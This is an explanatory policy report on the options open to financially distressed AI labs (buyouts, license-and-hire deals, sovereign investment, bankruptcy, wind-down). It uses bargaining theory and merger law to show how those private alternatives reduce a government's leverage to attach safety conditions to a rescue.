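# Alternatives to public rescue for distressed AI labs and their effect on government leverage

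## What can a distressed AI lab do besides asking the state for money?

An AI lab is a company whose main business is training large AI models. A frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the most capable ones. Labs pay for training before they earn revenue from it, and that revenue may never come, so they tend to rely on investors' money for years. When investors stop funding a lab, it may turn to the government.

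A public rescue is state support that keeps a failing firm in business, such as a loan, a guarantee or a purchase of shares. In return for rescuing an AI lab, a government might ask for safety conditions, such as letting outside experts test each new model before release or reporting serious incidents to a public agency. But the government has this leverage only if the lab needs its money, and a distressed lab often has other options.

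### What a lab owns and what it owes

A lab's most distinctive asset is its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They fit in a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The lab also has code for training and serving models, the data it has gathered, and its users, from monthly subscribers to businesses that have built its model into their own software. It has contracts with its researchers but does not own them, and California, home to many US labs, does not enforce most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor.

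Much of this loses value quickly. OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes press reports that attribute this at least partly to the poor reception of the company's newest model. In the same few weeks, Google's latest model took market share and Amazon released an open model. If a lab stops training for six months because it cannot pay for chips, its weights may be worth very little by the end.

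A lab's largest debt-like item is usually compute, the chips and data-center capacity it uses to train and run models, which labs often rent on multi-year contracts. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion through 2030, or 15 years of revenue at the current rate. Labs also borrow money and face lawsuits. Ruwitch's *An AI chatbot files for bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI, a chatbot company, filed for bankruptcy after a string of legal challenges and the loss of top staff.

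### Short of cash, or short of value

A distressed firm can be illiquid or insolvent, and the two problems call for different remedies. Suppose a lab has $1 billion in the bank, technology that a buyer would value at $9 billion, and $6 billion of obligations, of which $2 billion falls due this month. The lab is illiquid because it cannot pay this month's bills, but it is solvent because it owns $4 billion more than it owes. A loan would solve the problem. Now suppose a competitor releases a free model that is just as good, and the value of the lab's technology falls to $3 billion. The lab is now insolvent, with $4 billion in assets and $6 billion in obligations, and a loan would add to debts it already cannot fully repay.

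Central banks have traditionally based their emergency lending on this distinction. Sarah Bloom Raskin, a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, traces the idea to Walter Bagehot, the Victorian writer on banking. In her account (republished in *Comments from the Editors*, Raskin 2026), the "lender of last resort" tides over a blameless firm that would otherwise be solvent and can post collateral. Congress gave the Federal Reserve a version of this power in 1932, covering companies as well as banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Since 2010 the law has barred emergency loans to insolvent borrowers and programs designed to save a single company. Raskin worries that these limits mean little in practice, because the Federal Reserve and the Treasury have claimed more power in each crisis since 2008.

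It is hard to tell which kind of distress a lab is in. A bank's loans have a rough market price, but the value of a lab's technology depends on what its next model can do, whether its researchers stay, and what competitors release. A lab asking for public money will naturally describe itself as short of cash, and an official with a week to decide could not easily prove otherwise.

### Five exits

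A lab that does not want public money, or cannot get it, has five main alternatives.

- A larger company can buy the whole lab, taking on its debts along with its technology. Competition authorities may review an outright purchase of this kind and can try to block it.
- In a license-and-hire deal, the larger company hires the lab's key staff and pays for the right to use its technology, but does not buy the lab itself. The press often calls this an acqui-hire.
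- A sovereign investor, meaning a fund or company that invests on behalf of a state, can supply new money. The best-known candidates are in the Gulf. The lab carries on, with a foreign government somewhere behind one of its shareholders.
- The lab can file under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a firm keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets under a court's supervision.
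- It can wind down, which means that it stops work, pays what it can and dissolves.

A distressed lab's options depend on whether it is insolvent or only short of cash. A solvent lab that needs cash may find a buyer or a new investor. An insolvent lab is a poor purchase because the buyer would inherit its debts. A company that wants the lab's technology therefore has good reason to hire the staff and take a license, or to wait and buy the assets out of bankruptcy.

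A lab can have several of these options at once. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia was in early talks with Reflection AI, a US lab that two former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024. Nvidia had already invested $800 million in it. The companies were discussing a full purchase, a deal to hire core researchers and license the technology, a further investment, and a supply of chips and compute, according to Kwon (2026), in *엔비디아, '딥시크 대항마' 리플렉션 AI 인수 협상…추가 투자도 검토*. The hiring and licensing deal was attractive because it could spare Nvidia a lengthy review, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*. Reflection had released its first model that month with weights anyone could download, so a buyer would mostly have been paying for the staff and their future work.

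### The argument over rescue

The American debate about rescuing AI companies began in earnest in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that she expected the federal government to provide a "backstop" for the financing of the company's data centers. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly". She soon withdrew the word in a LinkedIn post, saying it had "muddied the point". Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* describes the exchange and the later clarification from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that it had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

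David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, answered on X that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, "others will take its place". This is reasonable as economics, but it overlooks the failed lab's model weights and researchers, which would still go somewhere, on terms that someone would set.

Sacks's position also proved less firm than it sounded. Within weeks he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth, that a reversal would risk recession, and that "We can’t afford to go backwards". *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, quotes this remark and Friar's as early hints of a request for help. Matthew Scherer, who wrote the report, argues that the usual grounds for a bailout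 do not apply because the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, and its collapse would not spread through the financial system as a bank failure does. He thinks other policies would deal better with the damage from a crash.

Scherer borrows the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which use cash, share purchases or guarantees, and covert ones, which relieve companies of taxes, rules or other legal obligations. Much of the argument in late 2026 has been about the covert kind. In November the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a large bill that would ease permits for energy projects and data centers, and sent it to the House. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) concede that the bill wouldn't charge taxpayers for a rescue but argue that it would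 still shelter the industry from market discipline. Raskin calls the bill phase one, with a financial phase to follow.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* that the US government has already begun bailing out the industry. It cites federal investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centers, and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centers. But the institute itself defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and Microsoft was not about to collapse. Most of the list is industrial subsidy, which gives the government no failing firm to bargain with.

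The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on the executive branch, sought the firmest pledge. On November 20, 2026, as Nvidia's shares were falling, it called on Democrats to rule out public funds for the industry "under any circumstance" (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Common Dreams covered the call the same day in *‘Not One Dollar’* (2026). The group's case is mostly political. In August, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) had argued in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that the Obama administration never recovered from the perception that it had saved the bankers and held nobody to account. Fewer people are behind the campaign than its output suggests, since Scherer and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis wrote or co-wrote much of it.

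Raskin fears that the president's allies would be rescued without conditions, on whatever terms suit them. The Revolving Door Project opposes any rescue, and its pledge would rule out even one with strict safety conditions. Fierce opponents of the industry are therefore trying to block the very money that others hope to use to obtain such conditions.

### Is a crash a chance to regulate?

Some people who work on AI safety see a crash as a rare chance to regulate the industry, whether or not the state rescues the labs. They argue that AI executives have resisted regulation because they had money, good press and access to politicians. In a crash, executives would lose some of each and would be busy saving their companies. Artists, environmentalists, displaced workers and others with a grievance against the industry could then join forces to win limits on compute, rules against scraping data,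 and liability for harmful products. They could also push agencies to enforce existing laws. The chance would be brief, so advocates would have to prepare before the crash.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, expects close to the reverse for safety policy. In *Bubble Politics*, he argues that a market correction would barely slow the leading developers, because most of the computing capacity for the next few years already has funding. He thinks it would do more harm to advocates of safety rules. They earned their standing by predicting that AI would advance faster than others expected, and policymakers would take a crash as proof that they were wrong. Leicht wrote this around the release of GPT-5 in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a politician would probably find it harder now to conclude from a fall in share prices that the technology had fizzled.

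The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Those who see a crash as an opening for regulation accept that rules aimed at very advanced AI would become harder to pass, since the public would doubt that such systems were coming. Leicht, on the other side, expects anti-AI populism to gain ground. So a crash might well bring tougher rules on data centers or copyright but weaker support for measures like testing models for dangerous abilities, the kind a safety condition usually involves.

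The little evidence so far does not support the optimists. As investors began to leave AI stocks in November 2026, the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents, and Trump warned against regulation that would stifle the industry. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer cite both, along with the securities regulator's move over the summer to exempt certain data-center debt from key rules. They write as critics, and the White House presented the liability change as an overdue update. Still, the government responded to the first signs of strain by moving toward lighter rules. The new Democratic majority that takes its seats in Congress in January 2027 could change the response to a deeper fall.

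### Who is in distress in late 2026

The two largest independent US labs are in very different positions, and neither is failing. Anthropic went public in November, raising $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. Reports disagree on how the shares have performed since. Forlini reported on December 4 that they were 45% above the offer price. Two days earlier, Dina (2026), citing the *Financial Times* in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, put the company's value slightly below its value at listing. At either valuation, Anthropic can raise money from the public markets. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $567 million.

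OpenAI's was about $13.5 billion. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, Dina reports. It has had to give investors more time to complete a $20 billion funding round, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. But a source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last nearly three years at this year's pace. In July, the company projected a total outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, so it would still have to find something like $100 billion elsewhere. It is counting on revenue tripling next year and on a stock market listing. OpenAI is under pressure, but it is far from needing a rescue this winter.

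Distress has already reached smaller firms, though size alone does not determine which ones. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that Thinking Machines Lab, a much younger company than OpenAI, was in talks in September to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. Character.AI had no such backer when it filed for Chapter 11. Google had already hired away its founders and licensed its technology, according to McKim (2026) in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*.

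## Why do a lab's other options weaken a government's demands?

Suppose a government had offered Thinking Machines Lab a rescue with safety conditions in September 2026. The lab could have compared that offer with the money it was discussing with Nvidia. A lab won't accept terms that leave it worse off than its best alternative, so a private offer limits what a government can demand. It's harder to say how much a private offer weakens the conditions the two sides agree on, because economists have two standard ways of modeling a rival offer, and they give quite different results.

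### A rescue in numbers

In a hypothetical case, a lab is about to run out of cash. An unconditional rescue would leave its owners with a stake worth $12 billion, and liquidation would leave them with $1 billion. The government wants safety conditions, and each dollar the conditions cost the owners is worth a dollar to the government. The rescue is a loan that the government expects to recover in full, so it gains only the conditions. If the talks fail, the lab closes and the government gets nothing.

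The owners would accept conditions costing them up to $11 billion, because liquidation would leave them no better off. The government would rather have weak conditions than none. Any cost between zero and $11 billion therefore leaves both sides better off, so something else has to determine where they settle.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, offered a rule for the settlement between two rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's preferences. He measured each side's gain from what it would have if they did not cooperate, which economists now call the disagreement point. He then listed properties that a sensible settlement should have. No other deal should be better for both sides. Bargainers in symmetrical positions should gain equally. Removing a deal they would not have chosen anyway should not change the one they choose. The units in which each side measures its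 satisfaction should not matter. Nash proved that only the settlement with the largest possible product of the two gains meets all these requirements.

If the conditions cost *c* billion dollars, the owners gain 11 − *c* compared with liquidation and the government gains *c*. The product of these gains is 24 when the conditions cost either $3 billion (8 × 3) or $8 billion (3 × 8), and it peaks at 30.25 when they cost $5.5 billion. Nash's rule always gives bargainers equal money gains when they can trade in money and value each extra dollar at a constant rate. Each side therefore gains $5.5 billion, and the owners finish with $6.5 billion.

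In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein modeled the haggling that Nash had left out. The two sides take turns making offers, with no deadline, and both prefer a deal today to the same deal tomorrow. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain how this produces a definite result. Suppose the $11 billion at stake loses 10% of its value with every refused offer. The side making an offer keeps a share *x*. It must leave the other side 0.9*x*, because the other side could refuse and then claim *x* of the remaining 90%. The two shares add up to one, so *x* is 1/1.9, or about 53%, which is $5.8 billion. If each refusal reduces the value by only 1%, the side making the offer keeps barely more than half. When offers follow each other quickly, it hardly matters who goes first, and two equally patient sides end up with Nash's equal split.

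### Adding a private offer

Now a private investor offers the owners a deal worth $4 billion. This offer is the lab's outside option, meaning what it can get if it leaves the negotiation and deals with someone else.

The simplest approach is to treat the investor's $4 billion offer, rather than liquidation, as the owners' disagreement point, which is what they get if talks with the government fail. A rescue then creates only $8 billion of gain to share, and an equal split gives the government conditions worth $4 billion. If the investor raises the offer to $7 billion, the gain falls to $5 billion and the conditions to $2.5 billion. Each extra dollar in the private offer reduces the value of the government's conditions by 50 cents, even if the owners do not intend to accept the offer.

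Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, called this approach naive. In their analysis, an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would actually leave to take it. Without a private offer, the lab's owners would get $6.5 billion. If they threaten to accept $4 billion from the investor unless the government softens its terms, officials can ignore them, because the owners would lose $2.5 billion by carrying out the threat. The conditions stay at $5.5 billion. If the investor offers $7 billion instead, the threat is real. The government has to match that offer but has no reason to exceed it, so the conditions fall to $5 billion.

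| Private offer | Most the owners would bear | Conditions if the offer is the disagreement point | Conditions under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11bn | $5.5bn | $5.5bn |
| $4bn | $8bn | $4bn | $5.5bn |
| $7bn | $5bn | $2.5bn | $5bn |

*Invented figures.*

Both approaches give the same ceiling on the government's demands. This ceiling falls by a dollar for each dollar of private money the lab is offered, and a private offer of $12 billion removes all of the government's leverage.

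Officials should also look beyond the investor's opening bid. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues discuss a seller with one item and two possible buyers. In one standard solution from coalition theory, the buyer who values the item more gets it, for at least as much as its rival would have paid. So if the investor opens at $4 billion but would go to $7 billion if pressed, the owners' fallback is closer to $7 billion.

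### How people bargain in experiments

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested their outside-option principle on people who bargained by alternating offers. Its predictions of the resulting deals did well compared with the conventional predictions.

Later work with looser rules broadly supports the same conclusion. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, recruited 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all of them students. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. They could chat and make offers freely. Between rounds, the researchers changed how many eggs the hens laid, how heavily each farm was taxed, and how many hens each person would receive if the pair failed to agree.

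The most common deal was an equal split of the money. On average, though, the agreements came closest to a rule called "deal-me-out". Under this rule, the two people share equally unless one of them would do better with no deal, in which case that person gets only the value of their fallback. This is very close to the outside-option principle. Applied to the invented lab, it would set conditions at $6 billion with no private offer, leave them there after a $4 billion offer, and reduce them to $5 billion after a $7 billion offer. Nash's rule predicted the agreements poorly, even though the participants' fallbacks were what they would get if talks failed, which is the situation his rule describes.

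Some participants even accepted less than their fallback to get an equal split. In some rounds they gave up as much as 44% of it, but they seldom agreed when an equal split meant giving up 62% or more. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, had people earn their fallbacks instead of being assigned them, and still found that people made too little use of a strong position.

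The evidence is mixed. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance of sudden termination, and who moved first. The results largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions, although behavior tended to shift in the predicted direction. Players with no outside option demanded more than they should have, players with one seemed to expect this, and the outcomes were often wasteful. A government facing a lab with a rival offer might similarly ask for too much and lose the deal.

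The experiments probably understate how hard a lab would press its advantage. The participants in Paris earned only about 11 euros on average from the bargaining, and could see exactly what an agreement would pay the other person. Navarro and Veszteg think this visibility encouraged equal splits. A lab's bankers would feel little embarrassment about taking $9.5 billion of a possible $12 billion, and officials might never learn of it.

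### Which model fits a distressed lab?

The right disagreement point depends on what pushes the two sides to settle. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) worked this out for two pressures, losses from delay and the risk that negotiations break down.

Suppose delay is the main problem. The lab loses money while it negotiates with the government, but its owners can accept the private investor's offer at any time. If nobody agreed to anything, the lab would eventually close, so liquidation remains the disagreement point, and the private offer only sets a minimum for what the owners receive. In this case, conditions stay at $5.5 billion after a $4 billion offer and fall to $5 billion after a $7 billion offer.

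Now suppose that politics could end the talks at any time. A leak might embarrass the minister, or the legislature might vote down the money, and the lab would then turn to its investor. Each time the owners refuse the government's terms, they risk being left with the private offer. That risk worries them much less if the offer is worth $7 billion than if the only alternative is liquidation, so they can hold out for better terms. In this case it makes sense to treat the offer as the disagreement point, and the conditions fall to $2.5 billion.

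Other kinds of breakdown in the rescue talks would end the private offer too. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of two firms negotiating over a new technology when an outsider discovers a better one. If a competitor released a much stronger model during the talks, the private investor would probably leave as well. An offer that could disappear this way protects the owners less than its headline value suggests.

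Each side's attitude to risk also matters. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), each bargainer chooses how tough to be, knowing that toughness raises the chance of breakdown, and the more risk-averse bargainer ends up with less. Founders who have nearly all their wealth in one lab would ordinarily be at a disadvantage, but a decent private offer limits what they can lose, so they can take a harder line with the government.

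A lab can also gain leverage from money it receives during the talks. Muthoo distinguishes an outside option, which ends the negotiation when someone takes it, from an "inside option", which is what someone receives while the disagreement lasts. Suppose a cloud provider lets the lab keep running its models on credit for three months. The lab is still negotiating, but it can now hold out longer. This could weaken a government's position more than a buyout offer that the owners would never accept.

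The outside-option principle assumes that the lab hears the government's latest offer before it leaves, so officials always have a last chance to match a rival. Binmore and colleagues describe a variant by Shaked for markets in which people make quick, binding deals over the telephone. In this variant, a bargainer can make an offer and threaten to leave if it is refused, and the theory allows for the other side either believing the threat or not. A buyer who gives a lab until Sunday night to sign may create similar uncertainty.

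A real rescue would probably combine delay with political risk. In the United States, the risk of a political breakdown looks substantial because many people in both parties have spoken against a bailout. A government that treated a private offer as only a floor would then be too optimistic. For the $7 billion offer, conditions between $2.5 billion and $5 billion seem more likely than either extreme.

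### When the government fears collapse

So far, the example has assumed that the government loses nothing if the lab fails. But a collapse might cost the government $3 billion, perhaps because public agencies rely on the lab's models or because a bankruptcy would alarm investors. With no private offer, a deal with conditions of *c* would then leave the government *c* + 3 better off than failure, while the owners would still gain 11 − *c*. These gains are equal when *c* is 4.

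The conditions have fallen from $5.5 billion to $4 billion, even though the lab has no other option. Each dollar the government fears losing in a collapse reduces the conditions by 50 cents. If a collapse would cost the government $11 billion, an equal split leaves it with no conditions.

A lab therefore has a reason to make its failure look damaging, or to make it actually damaging by becoming hard to replace. Officials can unintentionally help it do this. When David Sacks wrote in 2025 that a reversal in AI investment would risk recession, he also gave any lab in trouble a rough idea of how worried his government would be.

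A private offer can relieve that fear, so it can help the government as well as the lab. Suppose the $4 billion offer is certain to keep the lab alive if the rescue talks fail. The owners' fallback rises from $1 billion to $4 billion, and the government's improves from a loss of $3 billion to zero. If these fallbacks are the disagreement point, the two improvements cancel and the conditions stay at $4 billion. With a $7 billion offer, the owners' fallback improves more than the government's, and the conditions fall to $2.5 billion.

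### Shrinking cash

An equal split also assumes equal patience. A lab with six weeks of cash usually needs a deal sooner than a finance ministry does. In Rubinstein's model, when offers come in quick succession, each side's share depends on how fast the other side loses value by waiting. If the owners lose value three times as fast as the government, they get a quarter of the $11 billion gain. The conditions rise to $8.25 billion, and the owners finish with $3.75 billion.

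For owners this desperate, the $4 billion offer that officials could previously ignore becomes worth taking, so the government has to lower its conditions slightly, to $8 billion. A $7 billion offer forces it to lower them to $5 billion. That is a reduction of $3.25 billion, compared with half a billion when the lab was patient. Private alternatives therefore weaken a government's position most when the lab would otherwise have been easiest to pressure.

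The investor can also see that the lab is desperate, and may lower its bid or wait. A lab that wants better terms from everyone should look for money early. Muthoo compares this to a union building its strike fund, and notes that Margaret Thatcher had Britain's Coal Board stockpile a year of coal before confronting the miners. Governments can also be in a hurry, particularly if an election is close or an agency would lose a service it needs.

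### Who negotiates, and what they know

The example treats the owners as the lab, but managers usually conduct the talks. If the government wants to replace the chief executive and the private investor promises to keep her, she may prefer the investor's offer even if the owners would get less. The outside-option principle can then fail, because an offer that looks too low to be a serious threat may still appeal to the person making the decision.

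Researchers can leave without anyone's permission, and if enough of them do, both offers may be withdrawn. Creditors might be more helpful to the government. They may have more at stake than shareholders when a lab is insolvent, and a creditor that the rescue repays in full has little reason to resist safety conditions that only reduce shareholders' profits.

Officials may not know whether a private offer exists, or how good it is. A lab has an incentive to exaggerate, and long delays can help each side find out whether the other is bluffing. An alternative can even hurt the side that has it. Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, considers a seller who does not know how much a buyer values the goods. A buyer with little interest can normally signal this by responding slowly. If the seller may sell elsewhere, delay becomes a less useful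 signal, more interested buyers stop accepting immediately, and the seller can end up with less. A lab that keeps threatening to sign with an investor might similarly get a slower and worse response from a ministry that had been willing to pay.

Governments can try to strengthen their position by making public commitments. Muthoo explains that negotiators gain power when backing down would hurt them, although two sides with incompatible commitments may reach no deal. A promise never to rescue a lab without outside testing could help officials insist on testing, but a flat no-bailout pledge could not.

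### Cheap conditions and expensive ones

The example's least realistic assumption is that a condition benefits the public exactly as much as it costs the owners. Letting outside experts test a model before release might cost the owners $200 million in staff time and delay, while the public benefit could run to billions. The owners would accept a condition that cheap even if they had a private offer of $11.5 billion. They might ask for something in return, but the deal would still be worth making.

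Expensive demands are more likely to fail. A government might want the lab to delay its next model by six months, or to give up a profitable product that the government considers unsafe. Suppose the delay would cost the owners $5.2 billion. That is within the $5.5 billion that the government could obtain without a private offer, but exceeds the $5 billion that remains after the $7 billion offer. Conditions are often large and hard to divide, so even a small loss of leverage can force the government to give up the one it cared about most.

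The total cost of the conditions is therefore a poor guide to how much safety the public gets. A government with weak leverage could still do well if it used that leverage to secure testing and incident reporting and dropped its more expensive demands.

### The labs that never ask

A government negotiates only with labs that come to it. Suppose there are ten distressed labs like the one in the example. Six have private offers worth more than $12 billion and never contact the government, two have offers of $7 billion, and two have no offers. Under the outside-option principle, the government obtains conditions worth $5 billion from each lab with a $7 billion offer and $5.5 billion from each lab with none. Someone who studied only the four rescues would find average conditions of $5.25 billion and might conclude that governments bargain well, but the average across all ten labs is $2.1 billion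 because the other six accepted no conditions.

Past rescues are a misleading guide to the terms a government can demand, because lists of bailout terms leave out firms that found money elsewhere. Barclays, for example, turned to Gulf investors in 2008 instead of the British state.

The labs that avoid public rescue may also be the ones that matter most for safety. A lab with excellent researchers and a model close to the frontier is likely to attract private money. A lab whose technology nobody wants has more reason to ask the state for help, but its promises to test future models may do little for safety if it never builds any. An exception would be a very large lab whose obligations are too heavy for any private buyer to take on. It might have capable models and still need the government.

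### If private money saves the taxpayer

One might object that this loss of leverage matters little, because the public doesn't have to pay for a rescue if an investor funds it. Safety conditions were compensation for spending public money, so a government that spends nothing has no claim to them.

The example so far hides this point because it assumes that the government gets all its money back. Suppose the government instead expects to lose $4 billion on the rescue. With no private offer and no fear of collapse, an equal split now gives conditions worth $7.5 billion, which leaves the government $3.5 billion ahead. If the owners have a private offer of $7 billion, they will accept conditions worth at most $5 billion, so the government gains no more than $1 billion from a rescue. The public therefore loses little if the investor takes the lab. If the expected loss were $6 billion, the government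 would be paying $6 billion for conditions worth at most $5 billion, and it would do better to let the investor pay.

The objection is right about the money, but the conditions are more than compensation. A private investor takes over the financial risk of owning the lab, while much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who own no shares in it. The investor may therefore decline to fund a $200 million testing program even if it would prevent several billion dollars of expected harm to those people. A private deal that saves the Treasury $4 billion and drops the testing could leave the public worse off overall.

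The government can require testing by law instead of making it a condition of a rescue. A rescue condition binds only the lab that signs the contract, and the government gets it only if the lab needs the money badly enough. A law applies to every lab it covers, including those that have rich investors or are not in distress. Owners cannot avoid the requirement by accepting a private offer, because the new investor would face the same requirement and would lower its bid accordingly.

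Rescuing four of the ten labs produced conditions worth $21 billion. A legal duty costing each lab $2 billion would produce $20 billion without negotiation if all ten stayed in business. It would also cover the six labs that never came to the government.

A government can impose requirements faster through a loan than through legislation. A finance ministry can write a testing requirement into a loan agreement in a weekend and tailor it to the lab. A legislature may need a year or more to pass a requirement that covers all labs, and the industry will lobby against it throughout. A lab with six weeks of cash will have signed a rescue deal with someone long before the law passes.

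## Who could buy a failing lab outright, and what could a government demand of the buyer?

An outright sale seems to leave a government more say than the other private alternatives to a rescue. The buyer usually has to notify the competition authorities and wait before completing the purchase, and the authorities can ask a court to stop it. But this leverage is limited, because Congress wrote merger law to protect competition and a company rich enough to buy a lab seldom needs public money.

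### From offer to closing

The lab's board chooses a bidder and signs an agreement that sets the price and specifies who bears the risk that the government objects. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, both companies must then notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department if the deal is big enough. The threshold is $133.9 million for deals that close on or after February 17, 2026, according to McDermott's *FTC 2026 thresholds for HSR filings, interlocking directorates*. Minority stakes and funding rounds can also require a filing, according to HeplerBroom's *New Federal Premerger Filing Thresholds Set*, so a large investor may face the same review as a buyer.

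Under the process the FTC describes, the companies then wait 30 days, or 15 if the lab is in bankruptcy, while one of the two agencies takes the case. That agency can let the deal through or issue a "second request" for internal documents and data from both sides. The companies cannot close until they have substantially complied and then waited again, usually for another 30 days. The agency can then drop the matter, negotiate a settlement or sue. The FTC used to be able to try a merger before its own administrative judge, but it now challenges mergers only in federal court, as Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports.

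A lab with six weeks of cash can survive the first 30 days of review but may not survive a second request, because gathering the documents often takes months. The buyer can lend it money in the meantime but cannot take control early. The law firm Bracewell, describing the 2026 rules, put the penalty for doing so at $53,088 a day. That is less than $20 million a year, a small sum for a technology giant, but a court could also unwind the deal. The Justice Department has recently offered a faster route with a narrower second request. Lawyers at Paul Weiss, writing in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, interpret this as a friendlier stance toward business.

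These rules have a gap for insolvent labs. When a buyer acquires shares, the filing threshold generally counts the price of the shares but not the debts that stay with the company. A buyer who pays $100 million for a lab that owes $6 billion may therefore not have to file. The agencies can still investigate, but they lose the waiting period, which gives them much of their bargaining power.

### The failing-firm defense

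The Clayton Act forbids purchases that may substantially lessen competition. A buyer can respond with the failing-firm defense, which argues that the lab was about to leave the market anyway, so the purchase removes no competitor.

The failing-firm defense goes back to *International Shoe v. FTC* (1930), in which the Supreme Court let a large shoemaker keep a Boston company it had bought. The Boston company faced a "grave probability" of failure and had no other likely buyer. The Court also found that the two firms had barely competed, so the defense was only one reason for the result.

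*Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969) made the failing-company defense much harder to use. Tucson's two daily newspapers had pooled profits and set advertising prices together since 1940, and they argued that one of them was failing when the arrangement began. The Court rejected the defense because the weaker paper's owners had not tried to sell it to anyone else and nobody had shown that it could not recover through bankruptcy. Congress gave newspapers a special exemption the following year.

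The agencies built these rulings into their 2023 Merger Guidelines, and Cahill (2023), a law firm, lists the defense among the arguments that merging companies can still make. It has three parts:

- The firm cannot meet its financial obligations in the near future.
- It has little or no prospect of reorganizing successfully.
- It has looked in good faith for a reasonable alternative offer that would do less harm to competition, and has found none.

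The agencies treat any offer above liquidation value as reasonable. Liquidation value is the most the assets would fetch for use outside the market. The guidelines describe enforcement policy and do not bind courts (Congressional Research Service, 2024), but courts have applied similar tests.

A hypothetical lab owes $6 billion and has six weeks of cash. A technology giant with its own leading model bids $7 billion, and a business-software company with no frontier model bids $2.5 billion. The lab's servers and other assets would fetch $500 million outside the AI industry.

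The lab passes the first test easily, unless an investor is ready to put in more money. The second is harder to pass, because Chapter 11 exists to let such firms keep operating. The lab could argue, probably correctly, that its researchers would leave long before a reorganization ended. But it fails the third test, because the software company has bid five times the liquidation value and the giant is therefore not the only available buyer.

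The lab's creditors would be furious, because the giant's bid would repay them in full and leave $1 billion for the owners, while the software company's rival bid would pay creditors about 42 cents on the dollar and the owners nothing. Creditors and owners would both have reason to argue that the software company couldn't finance its offer or would stop training models, and either claim might be correct. A weaker buyer might also be worse at protecting the weights from theft, which is not a factor in the failing-firm test.

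A lab with an aging model and no money for chips could also defend a sale by arguing that its market share overstates its future strength. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1974, when it let a coal merger stand because one company's past sales didn't reflect that it had already committed most of its reserves.

If the software company withdraws, the defense may succeed and the giant can buy the lab without conceding anything. The lab's desperation therefore weakens the government's position here, although it would strengthen it in a rescue. The government might regain some leverage by offering a loan that would keep the lab independent, because the lab would then find it harder to claim that it was bound to fail. No court seems to have ruled on that argument for an AI lab.

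### Why a merger settlement is a poor place for safety conditions

The FTC says a settlement must contain terms that will "restore competition". After the purchase of an AI lab, those terms might include licensing a model to rivals or guaranteeing access for businesses that have built on it. Outside testing of a model for dangerous abilities would not repair a loss of competition. If the buyer refused such testing, the agency could sue, but it would have to win on competition grounds, and a judge would design the remedy to fix the harm to competition.

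A buyer can agree to more than a court could order. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1986, but held that the terms of a court-approved settlement must further the aims of the law behind the lawsuit. Agencies sometimes interpret that limit loosely. When the advertising group Omnicom bought its rival Interpublic in 2025, the FTC made it promise not to steer clients' spending away from publishers because of the publishers' politics. The FTC justified this as a way to prevent collusion among advertising firms.

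A safety condition could use the same sort of argument. If two labs compete partly on how safe their products are, a merger might weaken that competition, and a duty to keep testing could make up for the loss. The European Commission did something similar when Google bought Fitbit, having Google promise not to use Fitbit health data for advertising. The legal reason for this apparent privacy rule was Google's strength in the advertising market. The argument works best if customers choose models for their safety. It would do little about risks to people who never use the product.

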